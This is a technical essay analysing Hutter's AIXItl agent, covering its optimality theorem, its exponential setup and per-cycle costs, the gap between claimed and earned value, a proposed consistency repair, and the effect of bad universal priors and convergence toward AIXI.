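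The check can be a direct calculation. Suppose a program consists of a rule for choosing actions and a separate routine for producing claims. In each cycle, the routine runs a fixed set of environment programs, each for a fixed number of steps. It lets those that reproduce the history interact with the action rule up to the horizon, then adds up their rewards, each multiplied by the weight of the environment program. It leaves out any program that does not finish within the step limit. The total cannot exceed V, because it contains only some of the terms in the sum that defines V, and none of the missing terms is negative. The same short argument works for any action rule. Since V depends only on the program's actions, the routine has to simulate the action rule but not itself.

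In the example above, A could justify its claim by running the first environment program, which returns a reward of 1 and has a weight of 1/2. D could justify its claim by running the second program, which would explain why D exceeds the time limit if that program is slow. B might then be a version of D that skips this calculation and makes the safe claim instead.

A policy program can sometimes count a short environment program in its claim without running it, even if running it would take far longer than t. Hutter gives the digits of π as an example of a task with short, slow programs and longer, faster ones. The short programs matter most for V because they have the most weight. Suppose a 10-bit environment program gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent names the next digit of π, but takes a trillion steps to calculate each digit. A policy program that uses a faster method would miss its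 deadline if it had to run that environment program to justify its claim. But if there is a proof that both methods give the same digits, it can claim 1/1024 for each remaining cycle without running the slow one.

Hutter also allows a self-checking program p to search for a formal proof of its claim in each cycle, which is more flexible than direct calculation. To establish VA(p) in advance, AIXItl's formal system must then show that whenever p finds a proof of a claim, the claim is true. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a consistent system of this kind can show this about its own proofs only for statements it can already prove, not for every claim p might consider. The program can avoid this problem by searching for proofs in a weaker system that AIXItl's own system can prove reliable.

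### Which part of the construction was new

Hutter describes running all programs up to a given length and time as a well-known, elementary idea. He says "the crucial part" he developed is the criterion for selecting the most intelligent agent. AIXItl replaces Levin search's quick test of a solution with a program's estimate of its future reward and a proof that the estimate is never too high.

Hutter also sees a resemblance to one aspect of human thinking. A person facing a decision considers several possible reactions, estimates their consequences as well as time allows, and chooses the best. AIXItl does something similar, but it requires rigorous proofs, finds them by blind search, and tries every program up to length l. Hutter regards it as inferior to human thinking only in computing time, not in the quality of its outputs. That seems too generous for any fixed set of limits. People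 often act on estimates they have good reason to trust but could not prove. AIXItl would exclude a program that did the same, even if its actions were better than those of every program it accepts.

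## What does the optimality theorem guarantee, and at what cost?

Hutter's optimality theorem guarantees that, in every cycle, AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program that meets AIXItl's time and length limits and passes its proof test. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines. AIXItl's computing time grows exponentially with the length of the programs, after a setup whose time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

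### The order and the theorem

The comparison uses the effective intelligence order, which ranks programs by what they claim. For two extended programs p and p′, Hutter defines it as follows:

p ⪰ p′ ⇔ for every k and every history h of k − 1 cycles, there are numbers w_1 ... w_k and w′_1 ... w′_k such that p(h) = w_1 ∗ ... w_k ∗, p′(h) = w′_1 ∗ ... w′_k ∗, and w_k ≥ w′_k

Each ∗ stands for an action, and the definition places no condition on these actions. Two programs that make the same claims therefore rank equally, even if they always recommend opposite actions. Both programs must also produce an output after every history, so the order excludes any program that sometimes runs forever. For the programs it includes, a search through the histories will eventually find any case in which p claims less than p′. If there is no such case, the search never ends. Hutter calls this property "co-enumerable".

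The theorem, number 14 in Hutter's chapter, applies to every extended program p that meets three conditions:

- p is at most l bits long.
- p takes at most t steps per cycle.
- VA(p) has a proof of at most l_P bits.

AIXItl is then "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p. Its construction depends on the three limits but not on p. Its size is O(log(l × t × l_P)), its setup time is O(l_P² × 2^l_P), and its computing time per cycle is O(2^l × t), where the O notation leaves out constant factors.

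The proof follows any program p that meets the theorem's conditions through the steps of the algorithm. In step 1, AIXItl generates every string of l_P bits, so it finds the proof of VA(p) and keeps p. (A shorter proof must be padded to the full length, for instance with repeated axioms.) In step 2, AIXItl discards only programs longer than l, so p stays. In step 3, the timer never interrupts p, because p always finishes within t steps. AIXItl therefore includes p's claim in the comparison in step 6, in every cycle and after every history. It adopts the highest claim as its own, so its claim is always at least as high as p's.

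The guarantee holds from the first cycle, with no error term. AIXItl can rank strictly above every program on its list. Suppose one program's claimed value is 0.5 in chess openings and 0.1 in endgames, while another's is 0.2 and 0.6. Neither program ranks above the other. AIXItl follows the first in openings and the second in endgames, so its claimed values are 0.5 and 0.6, and it ranks above both.

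The theorem's proof does not depend on the definition of V. Without the proof test, AIXItl would still rank first by following whichever program printed the highest number. The ranking is meaningful only because the test ensures that each program's claimed value is a lower bound on its true value. The ranking does not establish whether AIXItl itself achieves the claimed value.

Hutter also writes more broadly that, roughly speaking, if some or all AI problems have a computable solution, AIXItl is such a solution. He adds that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in computing time. The theorem alone doesn't establish either claim. For AIXItl to match an intelligent program, that program must also estimate its own value, have a short enough proof that its estimates are never too high, and give a high enough estimate to be selected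 when it has the best action. Hutter discusses these restrictions directly after the theorem.

### Programs that the guarantee does not help with

Some programs never overrate themselves, but AIXItl's axioms cannot prove it. An example can be made by adding one line to any program for which a proof does exist. The new line makes the program claim more reward than any policy could collect if the observations so far spell out a proof of 0 = 1 from AIXItl's axioms. If the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof, so the line never takes effect and VA(p) remains true. But VA(p) covers histories of every length, so a proof of it would also prove that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

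AIXItl loses nothing in this case, because the original program behaves identically and is still on the list. AIXItl is worse off only when an unprovable program has no provable equivalent within the limits.

Other programs have proofs that are too long. If the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance, a proof of VA(p) has to cover only finitely many histories. For each history, it can list enough environment programs, with the rewards they return, to show that the true value exceeds the claimed value. Such a list always exists if the claim is strictly below the true value. So a proof exists, but its length grows with the number of histories unless some general argument shortens it. In practice, proof length is probably a more common obstacle than unprovability.

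Other programs, such as program B in the earlier example, choose good actions within t steps but cannot justify a high claim in that time. They meet all the theorem's conditions, but the guarantee is weak for them because AIXItl need not act intelligently to outrank a program that claims 0.

Hutter did not think that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could produce good outputs by a process completely separate from any justification for them. He conceded that the justification might not translate into a reasonable estimate of V, at least not in a reasonable time. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a study of how much computation different kinds of competence require, mentions a system that illustrates this difficulty. Its developers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the values that a chess engine's search assigned to moves.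 The network plays strongly and selects its moves without searching.

The network's moves are justified mostly by searches that another program ran earlier. Even if someone converted the network's estimates to the scale of V, a proof that they are never too high would have to cover every possible position, including those the network gets wrong. To get onto AIXItl's list, the network would probably have to output much lower estimates, and AIXItl might then choose a weaker player whose higher estimates could be proved valid.

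### Computing time and memory

The table shows what the guarantee requires for example limits of l = 100 bits, t = 1,000,000 steps and l_P = 1,000 bits.

| Cost | Order of growth | Amount in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of AIXItl | log(l × t × l_P) | 37 bits plus a fixed part |
| Setup time | l_P² × 2^l_P | 10^307 steps |
| Time per cycle | 2^l × t | 1.3 × 10^36 steps |
| Memory after k cycles | up to 2^l × t × k | up to 1.3 × 10^36 bits after one cycle |

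AIXItl is a short program. Its fixed part generates strings, checks proofs, runs other programs and compares their claims. The rest is the three limits, which together take about log(l × t × l_P) bits to write in binary. In the example, l takes 7 bits, t takes 20 and l_P takes 10. Raising l from 100 to a million would make AIXItl only 13 bits longer, so for large l it is much shorter than many of the programs it runs. But it is not one of its own candidates, because it needs far more than t steps per cycle.

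Each cycle takes up to about 2^l × t steps, because AIXItl runs each of the roughly 2^l programs of up to l bits for at most t steps. Comparing the programs' claims adds little time, since a program cannot print more than t digits in t steps. If a cycle takes 1.3 × 10^36 steps, a computer that does 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 4 × 10^10 years to choose one action, or about three times the age of the universe.

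2^l is an upper limit, because AIXItl runs only the programs that passed the proof test, but the number that pass can also grow exponentially. A self-checking program can combine any action rule with the same routine for justifying its claims. If that routine takes 60 of the 100 bits, 40 are left for the action rule. About a trillion versions can then go on the list, as long as l_P leaves room for their proofs, and each additional bit doubles that number.

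The setup takes far longer still. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301, and checking each one takes roughly a million steps. On the same supercomputer, this would take about 3 × 10^281 years. A 1,000-bit limit is also very tight for a proof, since it allows only 125 characters of plain text. With a limit of 10,000 characters, AIXItl would have to check about 10^24,082 strings.

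Hutter's theorem gives no figure for memory, but it can be estimated from the algorithm. To continue every program from where it stopped, AIXItl must keep a separate work tape for each. A program can write at most one bit per step, so the tapes could hold up to 1.3 × 10^36 bits after the first cycle and twice as many after the second. Storing the first cycle's bits at one per atom would take about 60 million tonnes of silicon.

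AIXItl could save most of this memory by running the programs one at a time on a single tape and recording only the best claim so far. But it would have to replay each program from the beginning in every cycle, so the thousandth cycle would take about a thousand times as long as the first. It would still need a record of which programs had passed the proof test, and even at one bit per possible program, that record would take 1.3 × 10^30 bits, or about 60 tonnes of silicon at the same density.

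### Why the setup dominates

AIXItl runs the setup only once, so its average computing time per cycle falls the longer it runs. The Hutter chapter notes that the total computing time formally grows only linearly with the number of cycles. For any realistic lifetime, though, the setup takes up nearly all of that time.

The reason is that l_P must be larger than l, because a proof of VA(p) contains the text of p. In the example, l_P² and t are both a million, so they cancel when we compare the setup time with the running time. The total running time equals the setup time only after 2^1000 / 2^100 = 2^900 cycles, or about 10^271. Hutter elsewhere uses a life of 2^32 cycles as an illustration, which is far shorter. He writes that the setup makes the practical significance of the time bound "somewhat limited", which understates the problem.

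VA(p) doesn't refer to any particular environment, so every AIXItl with the same limits and formal system could use the same list from a single setup. But dividing the setup's 10^307 steps among ten billion agents would still leave 10^297 steps for each.

Hutter's discussion of RSA shows that the setup can also hide the work of solving a hard problem. Decryption is easy for AIXI only because computing time doesn't count. AIXItl has a time limit in each cycle, and factoring a large key would exceed any practical limit. Hutter writes that no practical setup time would be enough to find the factors either. But in theory, AIXItl could find them once during a long enough setup, and decryption would then be easy.

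This could happen, for example, if a policy program already contained the answer. A typical 2,048-bit public key is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each. A program that contains one of these primes can divide the key by it to find the other, check that there is no remainder, and then decrypt each message quickly. If l is 2,000 bits, the prime and the decryption method probably both fit. The same is true for every key of that size, so AIXItl doesn't need to know in advance which key it will encounter.

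Factoring is still difficult. The list can also include programs that contain each of the other 1,024-bit numbers instead of the prime, and there are more than 10^307 of those numbers. AIXItl has to go through the programs' proofs during setup and run all the programs in every cycle. Trial division, the simplest factoring method, would require no more attempts than that.

### What the constant 2^l leaves out

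AIXItl meets the goal Hutter set in April 2000, a computing time of c × t per cycle, but the constant c is about 2^l, where l is the length of the program one hopes to match. Doubling l from 100 to 200 bits raises c from about 10^30 to about 10^60. Ignoring c is therefore misleading, although computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, partly because a faster machine or better programming can make up for them.

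Nobody knows how long the shortest intelligent program is, but it presumably needs far more than 100 bits. The constant represents the work of finding it. In a simple example from Sunehag, a procedure searches for an unknown string of n bits by testing candidates one after another. If someone supplies the first λ bits, at most 2^(n − λ) tests remain, so each supplied bit halves that maximum. A programmer who writes an AI system by hand supplies many such bits, but AIXItl receives none, so it needs the full 2^l.

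Hutter calls the factor unreasonably large and a well-known drawback of methods of this type, but accepts it without further comment. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, describe algorithms that approximate AIXI from below as still impractical. They note that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear improvements in intelligence.

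AIXItl fits this pattern, since each doubling of computing power allows one more bit of program length. Suppose the supercomputer from the earlier example has to produce one action per second, with t still at a million steps. It can then run about 10^12 programs per action, so l can be about 40 bits, or five bytes. That is unlikely to be enough for both a useful policy and a routine to justify its claims, unless the programming language has most of both built in. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, l could rise by two bits a year, and programs would reach 1,000 characters in about 4,000 years, even ignoring the setup.

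In December 2000, Hutter was fairly hopeful about small applications. He argued that a direct implementation of AIXItl might succeed, "at least in toy environments" such as prisoner problems, because researchers had implemented Levin search and applied it successfully to a variety of problems despite its having the same factor of 2^l. In the later chapter he is more guarded, writing that a direct implementation is "at best" possible for small-scale toy environments.

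Both assessments mention only the factor of 2^l. This makes the comparison too favourable to AIXItl, because Levin search can check a solution directly, without first searching for proofs. Even with proofs of 100 bits, or about 12 characters, AIXItl's setup would take the supercomputer 400 million years.

### The best program for a given machine

AIXItl's guarantee covers only programs with a much smaller time limit than its own. In the five-byte example, AIXItl uses about 10^18 steps per cycle and ranks at least as high as certain programs that use 10^6. The guarantee does not cover programs that use the full 10^18 steps.

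That comparison is central to a different standard, bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a bounded-optimal agent as one whose program has the highest expected performance, over a given set of environments, of all the programs its machine can run. They contrast it with an agent that eventually works out what would have been the right action when it started thinking. A chess program of that kind would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long.

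Delay affects performance under this standard, because the environment carries on while the program computes. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will run out of time and lose. In Hutter's model, the environment instead waits for each action, so computing time never reduces the reward. With l = 100, AIXItl would lose every timed game before making its first move, even if someone gave it the finished list of programs.

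A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected performance. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best one.

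This is consistent with Hutter's doubt that a best agent exists for a given time limit. His standard requires an agent to be at least as good as every rival in every cycle and after every history. A bounded-optimal program only needs the best average performance, and may be worse than some rival in many individual situations.

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property that is closer to AIXItl's guarantee. In the average-case version, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. AIXItl would have roughly this property, with k of the order of 2^l, if claims counted as performance and we ignored the setup and the proof requirement. But Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous". To match every program that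 fits into 8 megabytes, AIXItl would need a k of about 2^(2^26).

The constant can be small when good components are already available. Russell and Subramanian consider an automated mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, which may be at any moment. The sorter has several procedures for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. When the next letter arrives, the sorter uses the best answer so far. On a machine four times faster, this program does at least as well as one designed for the actual pattern of arrivals. The factor is only 4 because someone has already found the best procedure for each fixed deadline, whereas AIXItl starts without any such procedures.

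Sunehag compares AIXItl's limits on length and time to the limits on information and work in *From Grind to Grasp*. That framework also counts the work an agent does to decide what to compute, and separately measures the work of acquiring a skill. In one construction, a search tries every routine up to a certain length on a fixed set of training tasks with checkable answers, then keeps the one that needs the least total work. Because a routine may never finish, the system alternates between running it and running an exhaustive method that is certain to find an answer. This search requires no proofs about the routines, but its guarantee covers only the training tasks.

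The search leaves the system with a single routine and the exhaustive method as a backup, whereas AIXItl's setup leaves up to 2^l programs, all of which AIXItl must rerun in every cycle. Even if the same program is selected a million times in a row, AIXItl still spends almost all of its time on the others, because it would lose the guarantee if it dropped them.

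## Does AIXItl earn the value it claims?

AIXItl does not always earn the value it claims. In each cycle, it adopts the claimed value of the program it follows, but that claim applies only if the same program chooses every later action. AIXItl may switch to another program one cycle later and earn much less. A stronger condition on claims would prevent this. Even then, AIXItl would earn the claimed value only on average over the environments in ξ, so the guarantee also depends on how ξ weights them.

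### Good choices without high claims

Hutter expects good decisions to come with some justification, even if a program cannot always turn that justification into a high claim in time. The chess network mentioned earlier is a difficult case, and so is a program that justifies its choice by comparison. For example, a driver may know that one route is faster than another without knowing how long either takes.

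Suppose that one cycle is left and only one environment program is consistent with the history, with its weight set to 1 for simplicity. The environment program returns a reward of 5 immediately for action 0, and a reward of 6 after a very long calculation for action 1. Program P plays action 1 because it contains a proof that action 1 always returns exactly 1 more than action 0. Since no reward is negative, P can claim 1. Program Q plays action 0, runs the environment program, and claims 5. AIXItl follows Q because its claim is higher, even though P contains a proof that its own action is better.

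A third program could calculate the reward for action 0, add 1, and win with a claim of 6. Hutter's view is therefore more convincing for the set of all short programs than for any single one, because only one program has to combine the good choice with a high claim. If no program within the limits does this, AIXItl tends to favour policies whose rewards are easy to calculate. It might take a small reward that a program can establish in a few steps over a much larger one that takes too long to establish.

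### Taking over from another program

Because AIXItl can switch programs in any cycle, each program must be able to continue a strategy that another began. Hutter gives the example of chess, where it is usually very difficult to take over another player's game. A program may also steer the environment towards situations that only it can handle, so that even a generally better program cannot replace it. Hutter thinks this is probably harmless when the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate games, because a better program can take over when the next episode starts.

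That reply covers only some environments, and AIXItl has no rule against switching programs in the middle of an episode. A better reply is that the condition VA(p) also covers histories that other programs produced, so a program that cannot play on from a given position has a low true value there and must make a low claim. If every claim equalled the true value, switching in the middle of a game would do no harm.

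This follows from a theorem in Chang (2022), *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. If an agent follows, at each step, whichever policy in a given set has the highest true value from the current state to a fixed horizon, it does at least as well as every policy in the set, from every starting state. Chang assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, which holds here if we treat the whole history as the state. Such an agent might still get stuck with a specialist mid-game, but it would do no worse than the best single program would have done from the start.

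Parallel rollout, a practical method, works in a similar way. It simulates each available policy after each possible next action, then takes the action with the best simulated result. According to the survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of the available policies with high probability, given enough samples. But parallel rollout needs a model it can sample from, and no computer can sample from all of ξ within a fixed time.

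AIXItl has only claimed values to act on, and these may be far below the true values. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) bounds the loss from such errors for an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value across several policies. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the best of the policies. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2. VA(p) doesn't limit how far a claim may fall below the true value, so ε can be as large as the true value itself.

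### A claim of 10 and a reward of 1

The problem already appears with two programs and two cycles. Suppose again that one environment program remains and that its weight counts as 1. It gives no reward in the first cycle. In the second, it gives a reward of 10 for going left and 1 for going right. Program A goes left in the second cycle, and program B goes right. A can justify a claim of 10 in the first cycle, but in the second it needs all its time to find the better action and claims only 0.

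| | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 | Total reward when acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Program B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIXItl | 10 | 1 | 1 |

AIXItl follows A in the first cycle because A claims 10, which is more than B claims. In the second cycle it follows B, because B claims 1 and A claims 0, and it earns 1. AIXItl has therefore claimed 10 and earned 1, even though neither program ever overrates itself. It would have earned 10 by staying with A.

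A better programmer could repair A by having it store its first claim and repeat it in the second cycle, but such a repair isn't always possible. Suppose two environment programs each have weight 1/2. In the first cycle, one shows heads and the other shows tails. In the second, going left gives a reward of 20 if the coin matches a certain bit and 0 otherwise, while going right always gives 1. Calculating the bit takes far more than t steps, and no proof short enough for AIXItl establishes its value.

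Before the coin lands, A can claim 10, because going left gives a reward of 20 in exactly one of the two environments, whatever the bit is. After the coin lands, going left is worth either 20 or nothing, and A cannot prove which, so it has to claim 0. B can still justify a small positive claim because its reward is certain. AIXItl therefore switches to B and earns 1, although staying with A would have earned 10 on average.

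### A condition that makes the combined claim true

The following repair is a derivation and is not part of Hutter's construction. It requires each program's claims to be consistent from one cycle to the next. In ordinary terms, a claim must be no higher than the expected next reward plus the program's expected next claim. With Hutter's unnormalised values, the condition after a history h is:

w(h) ≤ the sum, over all possible next percepts x, of [W(h, y, x) × (the reward in x) + w(h, y, x)]

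Here, y is the program's action after h, and W(h, y, x) is the total weight of the environment programs consistent with h followed by y and x. The last term is the program's claim after that longer history. It is not weighted again because Hutter's V already includes the weights of the environment programs. After the horizon, all claims are 0.

Program A fails this test in both examples because it claims 10 in the first cycle, but its expected immediate reward is 0 and it will claim 0 in the next cycle.

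If every program on the list passes, AIXItl's true value is at least as high as its highest claim. The proof works backwards from the horizon:

1. In the last cycle, no later claims remain. The highest claim is therefore at most the expected reward for the action that comes with it, and AIXItl takes that action.
2. In the cycle before, AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim. By the condition, this claim is at most the expected next reward plus that program's own next claims.
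3. In the last cycle, AIXItl's highest claim is at least as high as that program's, and step 1 shows that AIXItl earns at least its highest claim. So the claim in step 2 is also at most what AIXItl will earn.
4. The same argument applies to each earlier cycle in turn.

For a single program, this argument also shows that the condition implies VA(p), so the new test could replace the old one in AIXItl's proof search. It would guarantee that, after every history, AIXItl's true value is at least as high as the claim of any program on its list. Hutter's theorem is weaker because it guarantees this only for AIXItl's claimed value.

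The derivation assumes that a reward counts once it arrives, even if the environment program later stops responding. The test must also apply to the version of each program with its timer built in. Otherwise, a program could rely on its next claim, which AIXItl would set to 0 if the program ran out of time.

Planning research uses a closely related condition. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration* (2011) calls an estimate of future reward "uniformly improvable" if looking one step ahead never lowers it. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) uses this property in HSVI, a planning algorithm for problems in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant. HSVI keeps a lower bound on the best achievable reward. Because the bound is uniformly improvable, the policy that follows it earns at least as much as the bound.

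HSVI needs no proof search to achieve this. It starts with a very cautious bound, the reward for repeating one action forever in the worst situation for that action. Smith and Simmons designed its updates so that each one raises the bound while preserving the property.

A bound close to the best achievable value also shows that the policy is close to optimal. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) proves that, for a uniformly improvable estimate, any limit on the estimate's error also limits the loss of the policy that acts on it. The same holds for the repaired AIXItl, because its true value lies between its highest claim and AIXI's value. If the claim is within 0.1 of AIXI's value, AIXItl's true value is too.

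### What the repair costs

A useful class of programs can still pass the stronger test. A program that justifies its claims by the direct calculation described earlier can pass if, in every cycle, it uses the same set of environment programs and the same limit on each one's total steps from the first cycle to the horizon. Every environment program that finished before and still matches the history then finishes again, so the new claims account for all the later rewards counted in the old claim.

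Programs that search for a new proof in each cycle may fail the test, because they may find a proof about an average and then, as in the coin example, find none about the case that occurs. To pass, A would have to lower its first claim to 0. AIXItl would then follow B in both cycles and still earn 1. The repair makes AIXItl's claims true, but doesn't necessarily make it choose better actions.

AIXItl would do better in that example if it switched programs only when it could prove that switching would not lower the true value. It would then stay with A and earn 10 on average. But proving that B is at least as good as A would often require an upper limit on A's value, which is hard to establish, so AIXItl might keep its first choice long after a better program had appeared.

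The backward proof also needs a fixed horizon. Hutter allows the horizon to depend on the current cycle, so it can move forward each cycle. Suppose the agent always counts the rewards in the current cycle and the next one. It can take an offer only once, for a reward of n/(n + 1) in cycle n. One program takes the offer in odd cycles and another takes it in even cycles. In cycle 1, the first program can claim 1/2 for taking the offer now, while the second can claim 2/3 for waiting until cycle 2, so AIXItl follows the second and waits. In cycle 2, the first program can claim 3/4 for waiting until cycle 3, so AIXItl waits again.

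Both programs pass the stronger test, and each would take the offer if run on its own, but AIXItl never takes it. With a fixed horizon at cycle 100, AIXItl would take the offer in that cycle and earn 100/101. The claims equal the true values, so they do not cause the failure. Even an agent that planned perfectly with the same moving horizon would wait forever. The problem is less serious if later rewards are discounted. For discounted problems, Chang gives an upper bound on the loss from a moving horizon, and this bound falls exponentially as the agent looks further ahead.

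### Is AIXItl in the class it beats?

AIXItl is too slow to be one of its own candidates, and overstating its value also disqualifies it. It outputs an action and a claimed value in every cycle, so we can apply VA to it. In the two-cycle example, it claims 10 when its true value is 1, so VA(AIXItl) is false.

Hutter's theorem ranks AIXItl at the top of the effective intelligence order, but AIXItl need not be a valid approximation itself. In the earlier four-program example, AIXItl excluded program C for claiming three times its true value. By the same standard, it would have to exclude a copy of itself that claims ten times its true value.

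Suppose someone builds a second AIXItl with limits large enough to include the first one. If the second one's axioms imply nothing false, it will never accept the first one in an environment where VA fails for some history. It may still accept many of the programs on the first one's list. It is then guaranteed to claim at least as much as each of those it accepts, but not at least as much as the first AIXItl did.

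With the repair, the first AIXItl becomes a valid approximation, and the second could accept it given a short enough proof. The proof must show that every program on the first AIXItl's list meets the condition, which depends on that AIXItl's formal system being reliable. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own reliability in general. But AIXItl uses only the finitely many proofs of length up to l_P, so in principle the system can handle them case by case. A stronger system could use a general argument instead.

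The time limit would still be a severe obstacle. With the example limits used earlier, the first AIXItl needs about 10^307 steps before its first action, so the second AIXItl's time limit would have to be at least that many steps per cycle.

### How the claims depend on ξ

Even if AIXItl is certain to earn the value it claims on average under ξ, that value may be little guide to how it does in its actual environment. The weights in ξ depend on program length, and so on the choice of universal machine. This matters little for prediction, because switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a constant, and so changes the limit on prediction errors by at most a constant too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no comparable protection against the choice of machine.

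Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy π, however bad, and an environment that behaves exactly like the original ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the environment gives reward 0 forever, which they call "hell". They then build a new mixture that gives this environment weight 1/2 and the original ξ weight ε/2, for a small ε. The mixture is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

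Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards are scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the original ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent stays about 99% confident that leaving π leads to hell. If it leaves, it can expect a value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as π's expected reward under the original ξ is above 0.01.

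In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing, which earns 1/2. AIXI never departs from the policy, so it never learns that doing so would have been safe.

Hutter's theorem about AIXItl still holds despite this result, since its proof works for any definition of V. But a bad prior changes which claims are valid. In the same example, a program that departs from π cannot validly claim more than about 0.0099. A program that follows π is worth 1/3, so AIXItl selects it if it can justify a claim of about 3% of its true value. If such a program is on the list in every cycle, AIXItl follows π, as AIXI does. Otherwise AIXItl may depart from π, but only because no program can justify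 a high enough claim for following it.

The repaired AIXItl could still do worse than chance even if every claim were accurate. For example, a program that follows π might claim 1/3 and earn exactly 1/3.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Their machine reads the first m bits of every environment program as a mask that determines which of the agent's actions (0 or 1) to reverse. Since every mask has the same weight, the agent's actions have no effect on the probability of any observation or reward, and all policies have the same value. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. AIXItl would instead follow whichever program could prove the largest part of that common value.

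AIXI was already known to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when all computable environments count, including AIXItl and a program that always does nothing. This is because, for any rival that chooses a different action at some point, there is an environment that from then on rewards the original choice forever and gives the rival no reward.

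A simple test for whether a machine is natural doesn't rule out the bad priors in Leike and Hutter's proofs, although they regard the machines that produce those priors as unnatural. The test requires that the chosen machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to imitate the other. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The program that lets the standard machine imitate the dogmatic one can also be fairly short if π is simple. The test also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

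AIXItl also uses a machine to measure the length of policy programs, but the choice of machine matters less here. If another machine needs at most 10 extra bits for every policy program, raising l by 10 admits all the programs that fitted before, but multiplies the computing time per cycle by about 1,000. Raising l does not correct the weights of the environments.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration, because an agent that starts with a bad prior may never take the actions that would correct it. They point to Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds periods of deliberate exploration. Its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the machine. However, it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration can also lead it into a trap that no policy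 can escape, after which even the best possible value may be low. If AIXItl explored this way, it would sometimes have to ignore the program with the highest claim, and the proof that the repaired version earns at least that claim would no longer apply.

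## Does AIXItl approach AIXI as its limits are raised?

With a fixed horizon and a suitable formal system, AIXItl's true value approaches AIXI's as t, l and l_P all grow. But when several actions are equally good, AIXItl may never settle on the one AIXI would take. In the 2007 chapter, Hutter wrote only that he expected convergence "in some sense". The argument below supplies the steps, and later work shows where it can fail.

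### Programs with rising claims

Let V* be the highest true value of any policy after a given history. A computer can approximate V* from below, just as it can approximate the value of a single policy. At each stage, it finds the best plan for the environment programs that have finished so far.

Stopping at stage i gives a policy program, p_i. This policy considers every environment program of at most i bits and allows each one i steps in total from the first cycle to the horizon. In each cycle, it drops the environment programs that contradict the history, searches the tree of possible futures, takes the first action of the best plan, and claims that plan's value.

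Suppose one cycle is left and two environment programs remain. One has weight 1/4 and, after 100 steps of calculation, returns a reward of 1 for going left. The other has weight 1/8 and, after 10,000 steps, returns a reward of 4 for going right. All other rewards are zero. Then p_100 goes left with a claimed value of 0.25, while p_10,000 goes right with a claimed value of 0.5, which equals V*.

These programs are essentially the weighted-majority planner with a claim attached. Hutter rejected that planner as an agent because it searches by brute force, but that doesn't matter here because the argument only requires that such programs exist. The text of p_i is a fixed planner plus the number i, so its length grows only with the logarithm of i. One general proof of VA covers every i, so l_P can also grow slowly. The time limit has to grow much faster, roughly doubling each time i rises by one.

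### Can the program carry out its plan?

The claim p_i makes is a lower bound on V*, but this doesn't prove that the claim is never too high under VA. VA compares it with the reward p_i itself goes on to receive, and p_i might not follow the plan it has just evaluated.

Suppose instead that p_i has a fixed number of steps in each cycle, and two cycles are left. In the first, it has enough time to find that a 5-bit environment program gives a reward of 16 for going right in the last cycle, so it claims 16/32 = 0.5. In the second, it has a longer history to check and runs out of time before reaching that program, so it goes left and gets no reward. Its claim was no higher than V*, but its own true value was 0.

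The version of p_i defined above avoids this because it uses the same environment programs and total step limits in every cycle. The rest of its old plan therefore keeps its calculated value, and p_i can switch only to a plan that is at least as good. This reasoning depends on the assumption that a reward counts as soon as it arrives.

### From claims to actions

With a fixed horizon there are finitely many histories, so for any small number δ, some p_i claims within δ of V* after every one of them. Once the limits are high enough to admit that p_i, the optimality theorem gives a chain of inequalities:

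V* − δ ≤ p_i's claim ≤ AIXItl's highest claim ≤ the value of the best plan that starts with AIXItl's action ≤ V*

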